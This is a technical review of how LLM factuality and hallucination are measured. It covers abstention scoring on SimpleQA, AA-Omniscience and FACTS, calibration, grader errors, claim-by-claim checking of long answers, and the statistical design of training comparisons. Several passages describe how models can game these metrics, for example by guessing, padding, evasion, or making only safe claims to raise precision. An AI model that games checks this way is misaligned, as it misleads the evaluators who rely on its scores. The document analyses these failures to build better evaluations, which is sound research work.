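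Even without the second answer, telling the models about the penalty raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. These models could abstain more sensibly than they do by default, and much of their guessing came from not being told the penalty for a wrong answer.

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 also show that accuracy depends partly on how often a model guesses. When the question gave no scoring rule, the model declined about a third of the questions and its accuracy was 37%. Accuracy rose to 46% when the question included a note that wrong answers carried no penalty. If its other answers stayed much the same, it could have got roughly a quarter of the declined questions right, too few for guessing to raise its score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. A closed-book accuracy score can therefore understate a cautious model's knowledge by several points.

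The main objection to stated penalties is that real users don't state them. Someone who asks a chatbot about a train time doesn't add that a wrong answer loses three points, and a model that handles such instructions well may still guess when they are missing. Kalai and colleagues concede this and say that tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge for itself how much harm a mistake would do, although that is difficult to score. The three labels also leave out useful responses, such as "probably in the autumn" to a question about a birthday.

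Other benchmark builders have only partly adopted the argument. Jackson and colleagues cite it as a reason for penalizing wrong answers in AA-Omniscience. Cheng and colleagues agree that guessing is the best strategy when models are scored on accuracy, but they kept accuracy as the main measure for FACTS and report the abstention rate and F-score alongside it.

### Calibration

With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they gave ordinary answers, although they were given the rule. They would have scored higher by declining every question. Kalai and colleagues interpret this as strong overconfidence, since a model with accurate estimates of its chances of being right would answer only when the expected score was positive.

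A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence should be correct. Wei and colleagues measured this on SimpleQA in two ways.

The first method was to ask each model for its best guess and its confidence as a percentage, then group the answers by stated confidence and calculate the accuracy of each group. Answers with higher stated confidence were more often right, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. GPT-4o was better calibrated than the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini.

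The other way is to measure how often a model repeats an answer. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times, with a setting that allows the answers to vary, and took the most frequent answer. If a model gives the same name in 80 of 100 responses, its confidence on this measure is 80%. For every model, more frequent answers were more often right. For o1-preview, the frequency roughly matched the accuracy, so it was a better guide to reliability than the percentages the model gave.

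Asking every SimpleQA question 100 times takes more than 430,000 responses per model. Comparing two answers, as Kalai and colleagues did, applies the same idea with far fewer responses. Neither method catches a misconception that the model repeats every time. Wei and colleagues also grouped answers by matching their text, so two spellings of one name could count as different answers and make the model look less confident than it was.

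Good calibration alone isn't enough to identify which questions a model should decline. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 400 right, and states 40% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. If it answers everything, its net score is −20. The best it can do is decline everything and score 0.

Suppose another model also gets 400 of the 1,000 questions right. It states 90% confidence on 400 questions and gets 360 of them right, and states about 7% confidence on the other 600 and gets 40 right. It is just as accurate and well calibrated, but if it answers only the 400 questions it is confident about, it gets a net score of 32. To abstain well, a model needs to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, as well as having an average confidence that matches its accuracy.

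### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience encourages abstention in its instructions as well as its scoring. Jackson and colleagues tell every model the subject of the question and ask for the answer without an explanation. They also tell the model to say so if it doesn't know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

The instruction makes the comparison fairer because every model is told that it may abstain. But it doesn't include the size of the penalty. The net score rewards any guess with more than a 50% chance of being right, so a model that responds to the instruction by answering only when it is nearly certain will lose points by declining too often. The hallucination rate is also measured with this instruction in place, so users who don't ask the model to abstain may see more false answers.

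In the original results from November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 both had 39% accuracy, the highest of the 36 models. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81% and Grok 4's was 64%, which works out to net scores of about −10 and 0.

Only three models had a positive net score, so a program that answered "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, though declining every question would still score 0. Even the most cautious model tested attempted 42% of the questions.

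On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis listed these leaders for version 1.1:

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score, highest | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy, highest | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 at another reasoning setting, 67% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% |
| Hallucination rate, lowest | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

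A different model comes first on each measure, as in the invented example. The published figures imply roughly the following results. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, leaving 10% that it declined or got partly right. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly, leaving more than a third that it declined or got partly right.

Claude therefore gave about nine more right answers and about seventeen more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon. Claude would be the better choice only if a wrong answer did less than about half as much harm as a right answer did good.

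Argon's 4% doesn't mean it answers the most questions correctly either. It isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score can't be above about 46. With so few wrong answers, its accuracy must be below 50%, well short of Carbon's.

### Grading mistakes

All of these measures depend on a grader that can tell a wrong answer from a partial answer or an abstention. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses to SimpleQA, 100 with each label, and disagreed with the grader on two. That error rate is low, but the check was informal and covered models from 2024. Newer models often write longer answers, which are easier to misgrade.

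Hedged answers are the hardest to label. For the SimpleQA question of which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. Under the original grading instructions, "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" is wrong because naming van Dijk contradicts the reference, even with a hedge.

Haas and colleagues looked for such problems by having the original grader mark each response ten times, with a setting that made its judgments vary, and reading the responses on which it disagreed with itself most. They found four recurring kinds:

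- The answer is right but adds information or corrects the question. One response correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam for a period in 1949, then added that his term lasted until 1950.
- The number is close but not exact, such as 180 stars per hour where the reference answer is 200.
- The model claims that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find.
- The model pushes back without quite refusing, for example by saying that the series *Severance* never states how long a character worked in his department. The reference answer is seven years.

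They rewrote the grader's instructions in response. The grader now judges only the part of the response that answers the question and ignores additions that don't contradict the reference answer. If a response mentions several candidates but settles on one, the grader judges that one. If it doesn't settle on one, it counts as an abstention, so a model can't gain by naming every plausible person. The new instructions also include more examples of how models decline to answer, and numeric questions now have written ranges of acceptable answers.

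The effect of a grading mistake depends on the measure. Suppose the grader labels 50 of Model A's 450 wrong answers as abstentions. Its accuracy stays at 50%, but its net score doubles from 5 to 10 and its hallucination rate falls from 90% to 80%. If the grader instead marks 50 wrong answers as correct, accuracy rises by five points and the net score by ten, because each mistake removes a wrong answer and adds a right one. Measures that reward abstention therefore require more careful grading than accuracy does, especially in separating wrong answers from abstentions, where Ko and colleagues found many errors in Korean.

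A fourth label gives the grader another distinction to get wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as their grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. But two examples in its instructions are hard to reconcile, because the answer in each rounds to the reference answer and only one would earn a point. If the reference answer is 100 million, the grader should accept "100.2 million" as correct. If the reference answer is 28 million, it should mark "28.1 million" only partly correct, for giving more detail than the question needs.

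For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade every response three times and averaged the grades. They say that an extra label for unclear cases also made the grader more accurate. Averaging reduces random mistakes but not consistent bias, which is a concern when a Gemini model grades other Gemini models. The researchers therefore compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades with those of a panel that also included o3 and Grok 4, and the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

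## Checking the facts in long answers

Researchers usually check long answers one claim at a time. A grader can mark the whole answer to a short question right or wrong by comparing it with one reference answer, but a biography may contain forty statements, most of them true, and no single reference answer could list everything a good biography might say.

### From a paragraph to a score

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and a model replies:

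> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She died in Paris. Her life is an inspiration to us all.

A language model first splits the reply into claims that each state one fact, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie" so that every claim makes sense on its own. It drops the last sentence, because no evidence could settle whether a life is inspiring. A checker then looks for evidence on each remaining claim, in Wikipedia or on the web, and labels it:

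| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 | Supported |
| Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | Supported |
| Marie Curie died in Paris | Not supported (she died at Passy, in the French Alps) |

Factual precision is the share of checked claims that the evidence supports, here four of five, or 80%. The number of supported claims, here four, measures how detailed the answer is.

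The score depends on how finely the model splits the text. If it had kept "born in Warsaw in 1867" as one claim, precision would be 3/4, or 75%, for the same reply. Scores from different splitting methods are therefore not comparable.

FActScore, published in 2023, made this procedure popular. It has models write biographies and checks the claims against Wikipedia. LongFact followed in 2024 with prompts on a much wider range of subjects. Wikipedia alone couldn't cover them, so LongFact came with SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), a checker that searches the web. As described in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), SAFE has a model write a search query for each claim and gives it snippets from Google's results. The model then writes another query based on what it found, and after five rounds it decides whether the results support the claim.

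VeriScore, also from 2024, checks answers that mix verifiable claims with advice, opinion or fiction. It extracts only the verifiable claims and then searches for evidence about them.

These tools are still in use. Fan and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that most work on open-ended answers continued to rely on SAFE. *TriQua* (2026), a newer method for splitting text into claims, uses FActScore's biographies and LongFact as test material. *ElementCheck* (2026) compares its own checker with SAFE, VeriScore and two later tools, FaStFact and DnDScore. FaStFact saves money by searching only for claims that a model can't already judge with confidence, and it reads longer passages than SAFE's snippets. DnDScore concentrates on rewriting claims so they make sense outside the original text.

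LongFact's prompts, however, have become too easy for the best models, so the benchmark no longer shows which of them is more accurate. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI results in which GPT-5 models, without using search, got only about 1% of claims wrong on LongFact.

### Why precision needs a measure of detail

If the model had replied only "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", its precision would have been 100%. A model can raise its precision by making only the claims it has the highest confidence in, much as it can raise its accuracy on the questions it attempts by declining hard ones. This matters most when developers use precision as a training reward.

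LongFact's solution is a score called F1@K, which combines precision with a measure of detail. If an answer has n checked claims and S of them are supported, then

precision = S / n

recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs to count as detailed enough. If K is 64, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 10/64, or 0.16, so its F1@64 is 0.27. An answer with 48 supported claims out of 60 has a precision of 0.8, but its recall is 0.75, so its F1@64 is 0.77.

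K has no natural value, and changing it can change which answer wins. The table adds a third invented answer, which is longer and has many more errors:

| K | 10 of 10 supported | 48 of 60 supported | 90 of 150 supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | **1.00** | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| 64 | 0.27 | **0.77** | 0.75 |
| 128 | 0.14 | 0.51 | **0.65** |

Each answer comes first at one value of K. At 128, the winner is an answer with 60 unsupported claims.

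If K is set at the median number of claims in the tested models' answers, adding a few wordy models to the test would raise K and lower the scores of terse models whose answers hadn't changed. A single K also applies to every prompt, although a request for Curie's birthplace needs one claim and a request for her life story might need fifty.

F1@K can also reward padding. While an answer has fewer than K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(n + K). As with the F-score on short questions, adding a claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. The answer with ten supported claims scored 0.27, so any extra claim with more than about a 14% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. Once an answer has K supported claims, it gets no more credit for detail, so another claim helps only if it is more likely to be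 supported than the answer's average claim.

Researchers can avoid choosing K by reporting precision and detail as two separate numbers, though this doesn't give a single ranking. Neither approach distinguishes important claims from trivial ones. "Marie Curie was a scientist" adds as much to S as a claim about either of her Nobel Prizes, so an answer can score well on detail and still omit what the user most needed to know.

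### Listing the essential facts in advance

For each question in FACTS Multimodal, the part of Google's FACTS suite that covers questions about pictures, annotators wrote a rubric of relevant facts and marked some as essential. A grader model then checks each response for coverage, meaning that it includes the essential facts, and for no-contradiction, meaning that nothing in it conflicts with the rubric, common knowledge or the picture. Cheng and colleagues count a response as accurate only if it passes both checks.

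One question shows a Mexican locomotive and asks what it is and when it was introduced. The example response identifies the engine and adds a lot of history, but it gives the dates 1939 and 1945, while the rubric gives 1949. It fails both for missing one essential fact and for contradicting the rubric.

These are the results for six of the fifteen models, in per cent:

| Model | Coverage | No contradiction | Accuracy (both) |
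|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.7 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.4 | 57.3 | 46.1 |
| GPT-5 | 59.9 | 64.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.8 | 65.1 | 41.5 |
| o3 | 62.2 | 55.7 | 39.9 |
| Grok 4 | 57.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 |

Gemini models tend to include more of the essential facts. The GPT models tend to contradict those facts less often, though OpenAI's o3 contradicts them more often than either Gemini model in the table.

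Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have nearly the same accuracy, within the margin of error, but they fail in different ways. Subtracting accuracy from each of the other columns gives the share of responses with only one kind of failure. About 21% of Gemini's responses cover the essential facts but contain a contradiction, compared with 16% of GPT-5's. About 21% of GPT-5's responses contain no contradiction but leave out essential facts, compared with 12% of Gemini's. A score for contradictions alone would have put GPT-5 clearly ahead.

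Under the no-contradiction rule, one small mistake fails the whole response. In another of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a response about a mural of the first nine letters of the alphabet covers all four essential facts but fails because it describes the artist's signature as white, when the rubric lists it as black. The rule puts long responses at a disadvantage. If each claim independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, a response with 10 claims would be free of errors 82% of the time, and one with 40 claims only 45% of the time.

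The grader also makes many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human raters, passing a response on coverage if it included about half of the essential facts. The grader failed 36% of the responses that people had passed and passed 17% of those that people had failed. It found 78% of the contradictions that people had marked, but more than a third of the contradictions it reported were ones that people hadn't marked. Differences of two or three points between models on this test therefore mean little.

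### Disqualifying evasive answers

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of work. FACTS Grounding, in which models answer from a supplied document, uses a safeguard that takes less work. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, check each response for unsupported claims and for whether it sufficiently addresses the user's request. If it doesn't, Cheng and colleagues call it ineligible and count it as inaccurate, even if everything in it is true. For example, a vague reply about a company's Q3 revenue that gives none of the reasons it fell is ineligible.

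The rule stops models from scoring well by saying almost nothing, which is the easiest way to cheat. It is less useful against milder omissions, because the verdict is yes or no. If the financial report gave six reasons for the fall, a response with three of them would probably pass, and would then score the same as a response with all six, with less risk of an unsupported claim. Cheng and colleagues publish only the scores after disqualification, so their results don't show how many responses were disqualified or whether the rule lowers some models' scores more than others.

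They do report how well the judges detect unsupported claims, based on 320 responses that people had also rated. People accepted 252 of these and rejected 68. The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Judge | Caught, of the 68 that people rejected | Wrongly rejected, of the 252 that people accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (used in the first version) | 10 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 | 42 |
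| GPT-5 | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch far more unsupported responses than Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but people accepted most of the responses that these judges reject. Gemini 2.5 Flash agrees with people 76% of the time, and GPT-5 agrees 72% of the time. A judge that accepted everything would have agreed 79% of the time, because people accepted 79% of the responses. Cheng and colleagues chose the judges by a measure that gives equal weight to accepted and rejected responses. This is sensible, since a judge that accepts everything would give every model the same score.

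On this sample, the two judges together would have given a score of about 70%, while people would have given 79%. FACTS Grounding scores are therefore more useful for comparing models than for measuring the true share of responses that are faithful to the document. Comparing models this way still requires assuming that the judges are equally strict with every model's writing style.

### Checking the sources as well

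HalluHard requires models to cite a source for each factual claim and then checks the sources. Fan and colleagues at the Swiss technical university EPFL and several German institutes designed it to be difficult even for models that can search the web.

It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One medical question asks how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer and for examples of their targets. Half of the research questions come from well-known papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from obscure ones with 5 to 30. After the model's first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns.

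Outside coding, the checker picks five claims from each response. It searches for each cited source in up to five rounds, opening web pages and PDFs instead of relying on snippets. It then judges separately whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The cited paper exists, but it requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

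Coding responses rarely contain citations, so the checker reads the whole response and fails it if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. For example, the code might call read_jsonl, a plausible function name that doesn't exist in the Python library pandas.

Fan and colleagues call the share of claims (or, in coding, of responses) that fail the hallucination rate. It is a different quantity from Artificial Analysis's measure of the same name. These are the failure rates from February 2026, in per cent:

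| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |

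HalluHard measures whether a model's citations can be trusted, which is a stricter test than factuality. A true claim fails if the model attaches it to the wrong paper, and a model without search has to recall both the fact and a document that states it. A failure rate of 84% therefore doesn't mean that 84% of the claims are false. A lawyer who has to cite the case needs the stricter test, but someone who only wants to know the rule may not.

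Search lowers the average a great deal, but not in every field. GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions is slightly higher with search than without it, and so is Claude's on coding. The two separate verdicts show what search does on the research questions:

| Model | Source doesn't exist or is wrong | Source doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 |
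| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |

With search, both models nearly stop citing papers that don't exist, but they still often attribute claims to real papers that don't contain them. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found, and many papers are available mainly as PDFs. They also found that Claude cited more encyclopaedic pages and GPT more research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from citing sources it could read, which doesn't show that it reads papers more carefully.

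In the three fields with citations, failure rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a model's first answer appeared again later, which suggests that models build on their own mistakes. A test with only one question would miss this. In coding, the failure rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Fan and colleagues recognise that a model can improve its precision by making fewer claims, and say that checking a fixed number of claims per response reduces the problem. This method stops long responses from dominating the average. But five claims randomly chosen from a response have, on average, the same failure rate as the whole response, so a model that makes only a few safe claims still scores better.

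Their figures on reasoning effort show why detail matters. On the legal questions, Claude Opus 4.5 had almost the same failure rate at low effort (46.2%) as at high effort (44.8%). But at low effort many responses had fewer than five claims to check, and the total was 1,184, compared with 1,454 at high effort. Higher effort therefore raised the number of claims that passed from about 640 to 800, and the number that failed from about 550 to 650. The failure rate barely reflects this change, and whether it is an improvement depends on how much harm a false citation does.

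The team also gave models 350 short questions, some about real but obscure things, such as works by little-known artists in local galleries, and others about things that don't exist. Models tended to guess about the real things and declined to answer more often about the invented ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that a few traces of an obscure item in the training data are enough to lead a model to guess. Models also declined much more often on these short questions than in their long answers, so a model that seems cautious on a short-answer benchmark may still make many doubtful claims in a long answer.

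All these models have newer successors, which may do better.

### How far the graders can be trusted

To test their checker, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students label more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. This took around ten hours, because the students had to understand the papers first. The table shows how often each automatic checker matched the labels the students settled on:

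| Comparison | Does the source exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three checkers are about as reliable as a person at determining whether a source exists, but less reliable than a second student would be at judging whether it supports the claim. HalluHard's checker did best and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model, but it beat SAFE by only about seven claims, all from ten responses in one field.

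Agreement of 80 or 90% is also less impressive when most claims have the same label. Without search, 74 to 84% of the two models' claims on research questions failed the second check. If the students' sample was similar, a checker that failed every claim would have agreed with them nearly as often as SAFE did.

Some of SAFE's errors arise because its evidence is limited to snippets. It can reject a true claim because the supporting sentence is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues expect this to matter most for technical and little-known facts. A widely documented fact, such as Curie's birthplace, will appear in almost any snippet about her.

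Splitting the text seems to cause fewer errors, at least with recent models. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misrepresented the response, and another 13 were accurate but didn't make sense alone, which makes it harder to search for evidence. The responses were biographies and texts on science and geography. Legal or medical arguments may be harder to split.

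A splitting error can hide a factual error that the test should catch. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a case in which a response gives the wrong birth date for the actor Lanny Flaherty, but the splitting model writes down the correct one. The checker would then count the response's date as correct.

People also disagree about what makes a good split. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three language-processing specialists judged splits on five criteria, without knowing which method had produced each split. All three gave the same verdict in 74 to 93% of cases, depending on the criterion. Corrected for chance, their agreement ranged from 0.5 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

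Human annotators may not agree on whether a claim is factual. *FECT* (2025) studied claims that interpret call-centre conversations. Saying that a customer "chose" a plan, for example, may go beyond what is in the transcript. Two annotators working without instructions had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.28. A guideline that separated concrete words from subjective ones raised it to 0.58, which is still moderate. Claims about birth dates are much easier to label, but many long answers explain motives and causes. Human labels for those explanations are an uncertain standard for judging an automatic grader.

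Grader errors also distort comparisons of a model before and after training. Suppose a checker accepts a true claim with probability a and a false one with probability b. If the true precision is t, the measured precision is

at + b(1 − t)

If a checker marks 90% of true claims and 20% of false claims as supported, a rise in true precision from 80% to 90% appears as a rise from 76% to 83%. The checker understates the gain but gets the direction right. The result is more misleading if training changes either of the checker's rates. For example, the model may learn to write about better-documented facts, which makes it easier for the checker to find evidence for its true claims. If the checker then marked 95% of true claims as supported, measured precision would rise from 76% to 80% even if true precision stayed at 80%.

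## How to test whether factuality gains cost something else

To test whether factuality training makes a model worse in other ways, researchers need to compare at least three versions of the model: the starting model, the same model after factuality training, and a control that gets the same amount of training on the same prompts but without the factuality signal.

The control is necessary because any further training can change a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safety training. Without a control, researchers could attribute damage to factuality training when any fine-tuning would have caused it.

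The right control depends on the training method. If developers fine-tune a model on the most factual of ten sampled responses, researchers could fine-tune the control on one of the ten chosen at random. In preference optimisation, they could choose at random which response in each pair to label as better. In reinforcement learning, they could remove the factuality part of the reward and keep the rest.

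Suppose the starting model scores 70% on mathematics, the control 68.5% and the factuality-trained model 68%. Training has lowered the score by two points, but only half a point of that comes from the factuality signal. The half point is the relevant figure for judging whether factuality conflicts with mathematics, though a company deciding whether to release the trained model should consider the full two-point drop.

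A gap that small could also come from random variation between training runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, recommends at least ten runs with different random seeds. Few teams can afford that for a large language model, but even three runs each of the trained model and the control would give a rough idea of how much the runs differ.

### The same prompts and settings

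All three models should take the same tests of factuality, helpfulness and general skill, with the same instructions about guessing. A note that wrong answers carried no penalty raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on SimpleQA by nine points without further training.

If a model can reason before it answers, researchers should test it with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned such a model on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to safety questions barely changed until 90% of the advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as the share rose. A loss of factual recall or mathematical skill might also appear in only one mode.

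The scoring program can also make a model appear to lose skill when it hasn't. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting a model's final answer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the score moved from 23% to 57% on the same responses. Factuality training may teach a model to write "I believe the answer is 42" instead of "42", and a strict extraction rule could then miss the answer and lower the score.

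Researchers should also test the starting model twice and compare the runs, which Kaplan calls a null test. The scores may differ even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model give the same response every time. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that tiny rounding differences between machines or between batches of requests can change what a model writes. The gap between the runs gives a first idea of how large a difference can arise without training.

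### New ability or more caution

Suppose the starting model attempts all 1,000 questions in a test and gets 500 right. After factuality training, it attempts 700 and gets 430 right. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts has risen from 50% to 61%, and its net score from 0 to 16. But the starting model might have done just as well by declining the 300 questions it was least sure of.

To check this, researchers rank the starting model's answers by confidence and count the right ones among the most confident. The share of questions that a model answers is called its coverage. These invented figures are for the starting model:

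| Coverage | Right answers | Accuracy when attempted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 of 1,000 | 50% |
| 70% | 430 of 700 | 61% |
| 50% | 350 of 500 | 70% |
| 30% | 240 of 300 | 80% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives a curve of accuracy against coverage. The trained model is a single point, at 70% coverage and 61% accuracy, and it lies on the starting model's curve. The simplest explanation is that training taught the model only when to abstain, which a confidence threshold could have done without any training. The trained model would lie above the curve, and so do better than a threshold, if only 400 of the starting model's 700 most confident answers had been right, but it would do worse than a threshold if 450 had been right.

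In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this a comparison at matched coverage and apply it to TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method that uses the net score as its reward.

The result depends on how researchers measure the starting model's confidence. When Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens in its answer, 59% of the answers that the threshold withheld were wrong. With semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, the figure was 85%. For TruthRL, it was 84%. Using only log-probability would therefore have made the training seem to improve the model's choice of when to abstain much more than it did.

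TruthRL still made fewer errors than the starting model at the same coverage, because its answers had improved. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by following each question through training:

errors after = errors before − (answers corrected − answers broken) − wrong answers withheld

In the example, the trained model makes 270 errors. There are many ways to reach that number, including these two:

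270 = 500 − (0 − 0) − 230

270 = 500 − (40 − 10) − 200

In the first case, training changed none of the answers, and 230 of the 300 questions the model now declines are ones it used to get wrong. In the second, training corrected 40 wrong answers and made 10 right ones wrong, but the model was worse at choosing which questions to decline. Both versions end up with 430 right answers, so you can't tell from a point on the curve whether training left the model's answers unchanged. You can only tell from the question-by-question records.

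Abstention can also hide forgetting. *I-CALM* (2026) asks the model for its best guess after each abstention. If the trained model guesses right on 70 of the 300 questions it declined, it can still answer 500 of the 1,000 questions correctly, as it could before training. If it guesses right on only 30, the total falls to 460, and the model has lost some of its ability to recall facts.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a control model on the same data, rewarding right answers but not abstentions. They then withheld its least confident answers, using a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right. When both models answered the same share of questions, the control had an error rate 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's on average and did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Most of the advantage of abstention training may therefore come from practice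 at answering. The experiment covered three open models of seven or eight billion parameters and three older sets of short questions, so larger models may behave differently.

### Precision at equal detail

For long answers, the equivalent test compares factual precision at the same level of detail. Suppose the starting model's biographies contain 40 claims on average, of which 28 are supported (70%). After training, they contain 25 claims, of which 22 are supported (88%). Researchers can remove the starting model's least confident claims until 22 supported ones remain. If that leaves 25 claims, training only taught the model which claims to leave out. If it leaves 30, the starting model's precision at equal detail is 73%, and training has added 15 points beyond that.

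Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, used this kind of trimming to create training data. They split each biography into claims and asked the model whether each claim was true. They then dropped the claims to which it gave the lowest probability of "True" and had GPT-4 join the rest into a paragraph. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results, then plotted factuality against the number of claims for the trained model and for the starting model prompted for the same confidence. The trained model did better, but they describe the two curves as close.

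Their measure of detail is unclear because they define it once as supported claims relative to length and once as all claims, right or wrong. Only supported claims should count. Otherwise a model could replace supported claims with invented ones without lowering its detail score.

### Why "no significant drop" doesn't mean "no cost"

Suppose the starting model and the trained model answer the same 500 mathematics questions. The trained model gets 20 questions wrong that the starting model got right, and 15 right that the starting model got wrong. With n questions, l lost and g gained, the change and its standard error are

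change = (g − l) / n = (15 − 20) / 500 = −1.0 point

standard error = √( g + l − (g − l)²/n ) / n = √34.95 / 500 = 1.18 points

The 95% interval is the change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about −3.3 to +1.3 points. It includes zero, so a paper could truthfully report no significant drop, but it also includes losses as large as three points. A smaller test would have a wider interval and so would be more likely to show "no significant drop" even if the model had gotten worse.

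To claim that training causes no meaningful loss, researchers have to decide in advance the largest loss that wouldn't matter in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sets this margin at two points for accuracy. The trained model passes if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. At the usual 5% error rate for a one-sided test, the data rule out only losses larger than 2.9 points, so the model fails. The test's 500 questions were too few to tell whether training did harm, so the failure doesn't prove that it did.

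Singh gives a formula for planning the size of such a test. If d is the share of questions on which only one of the two models is right, and m is the margin, the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of passing when there is no real loss is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m² = 6.18 × 0.07 / 0.02² ≈ 1,080

If the true loss is one point, the test has to distinguish a loss of one point from a loss of two, which takes about four times as many questions. Such planning seems rare. Singh examined 16 claims that a compressed model (one made smaller or cheaper to run) was as good as the original, and none came with a margin stated in advance.

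Researchers who find a margin arbitrary can instead report the smallest margin their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. Here they would report that a loss of more than 2.9 points is unlikely, and readers could decide whether a loss of up to that size is acceptable.

The calculation above is paired, meaning it compares the two models question by question. If both models were right about 70% of the time, treating their scores as coming from separate tests would raise the margin of error from 2.3 points to 5.7. Miller (2024) notes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that pairing improves precision without requiring extra questions. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces the error further. For HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang (2025) estimates in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that the smallest significant difference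 falls from 11 points with neither technique to between 2 and 4 points with both.

The numbers of lost and gained questions are also worth reporting, not just the difference between them. A model that lost 120 questions and gained 115 would have the same −1.0 point change, but its 95% interval would run from −7 to +5. Singh found 145 published comparisons in which a compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In 128 of them, the two models got different questions right.

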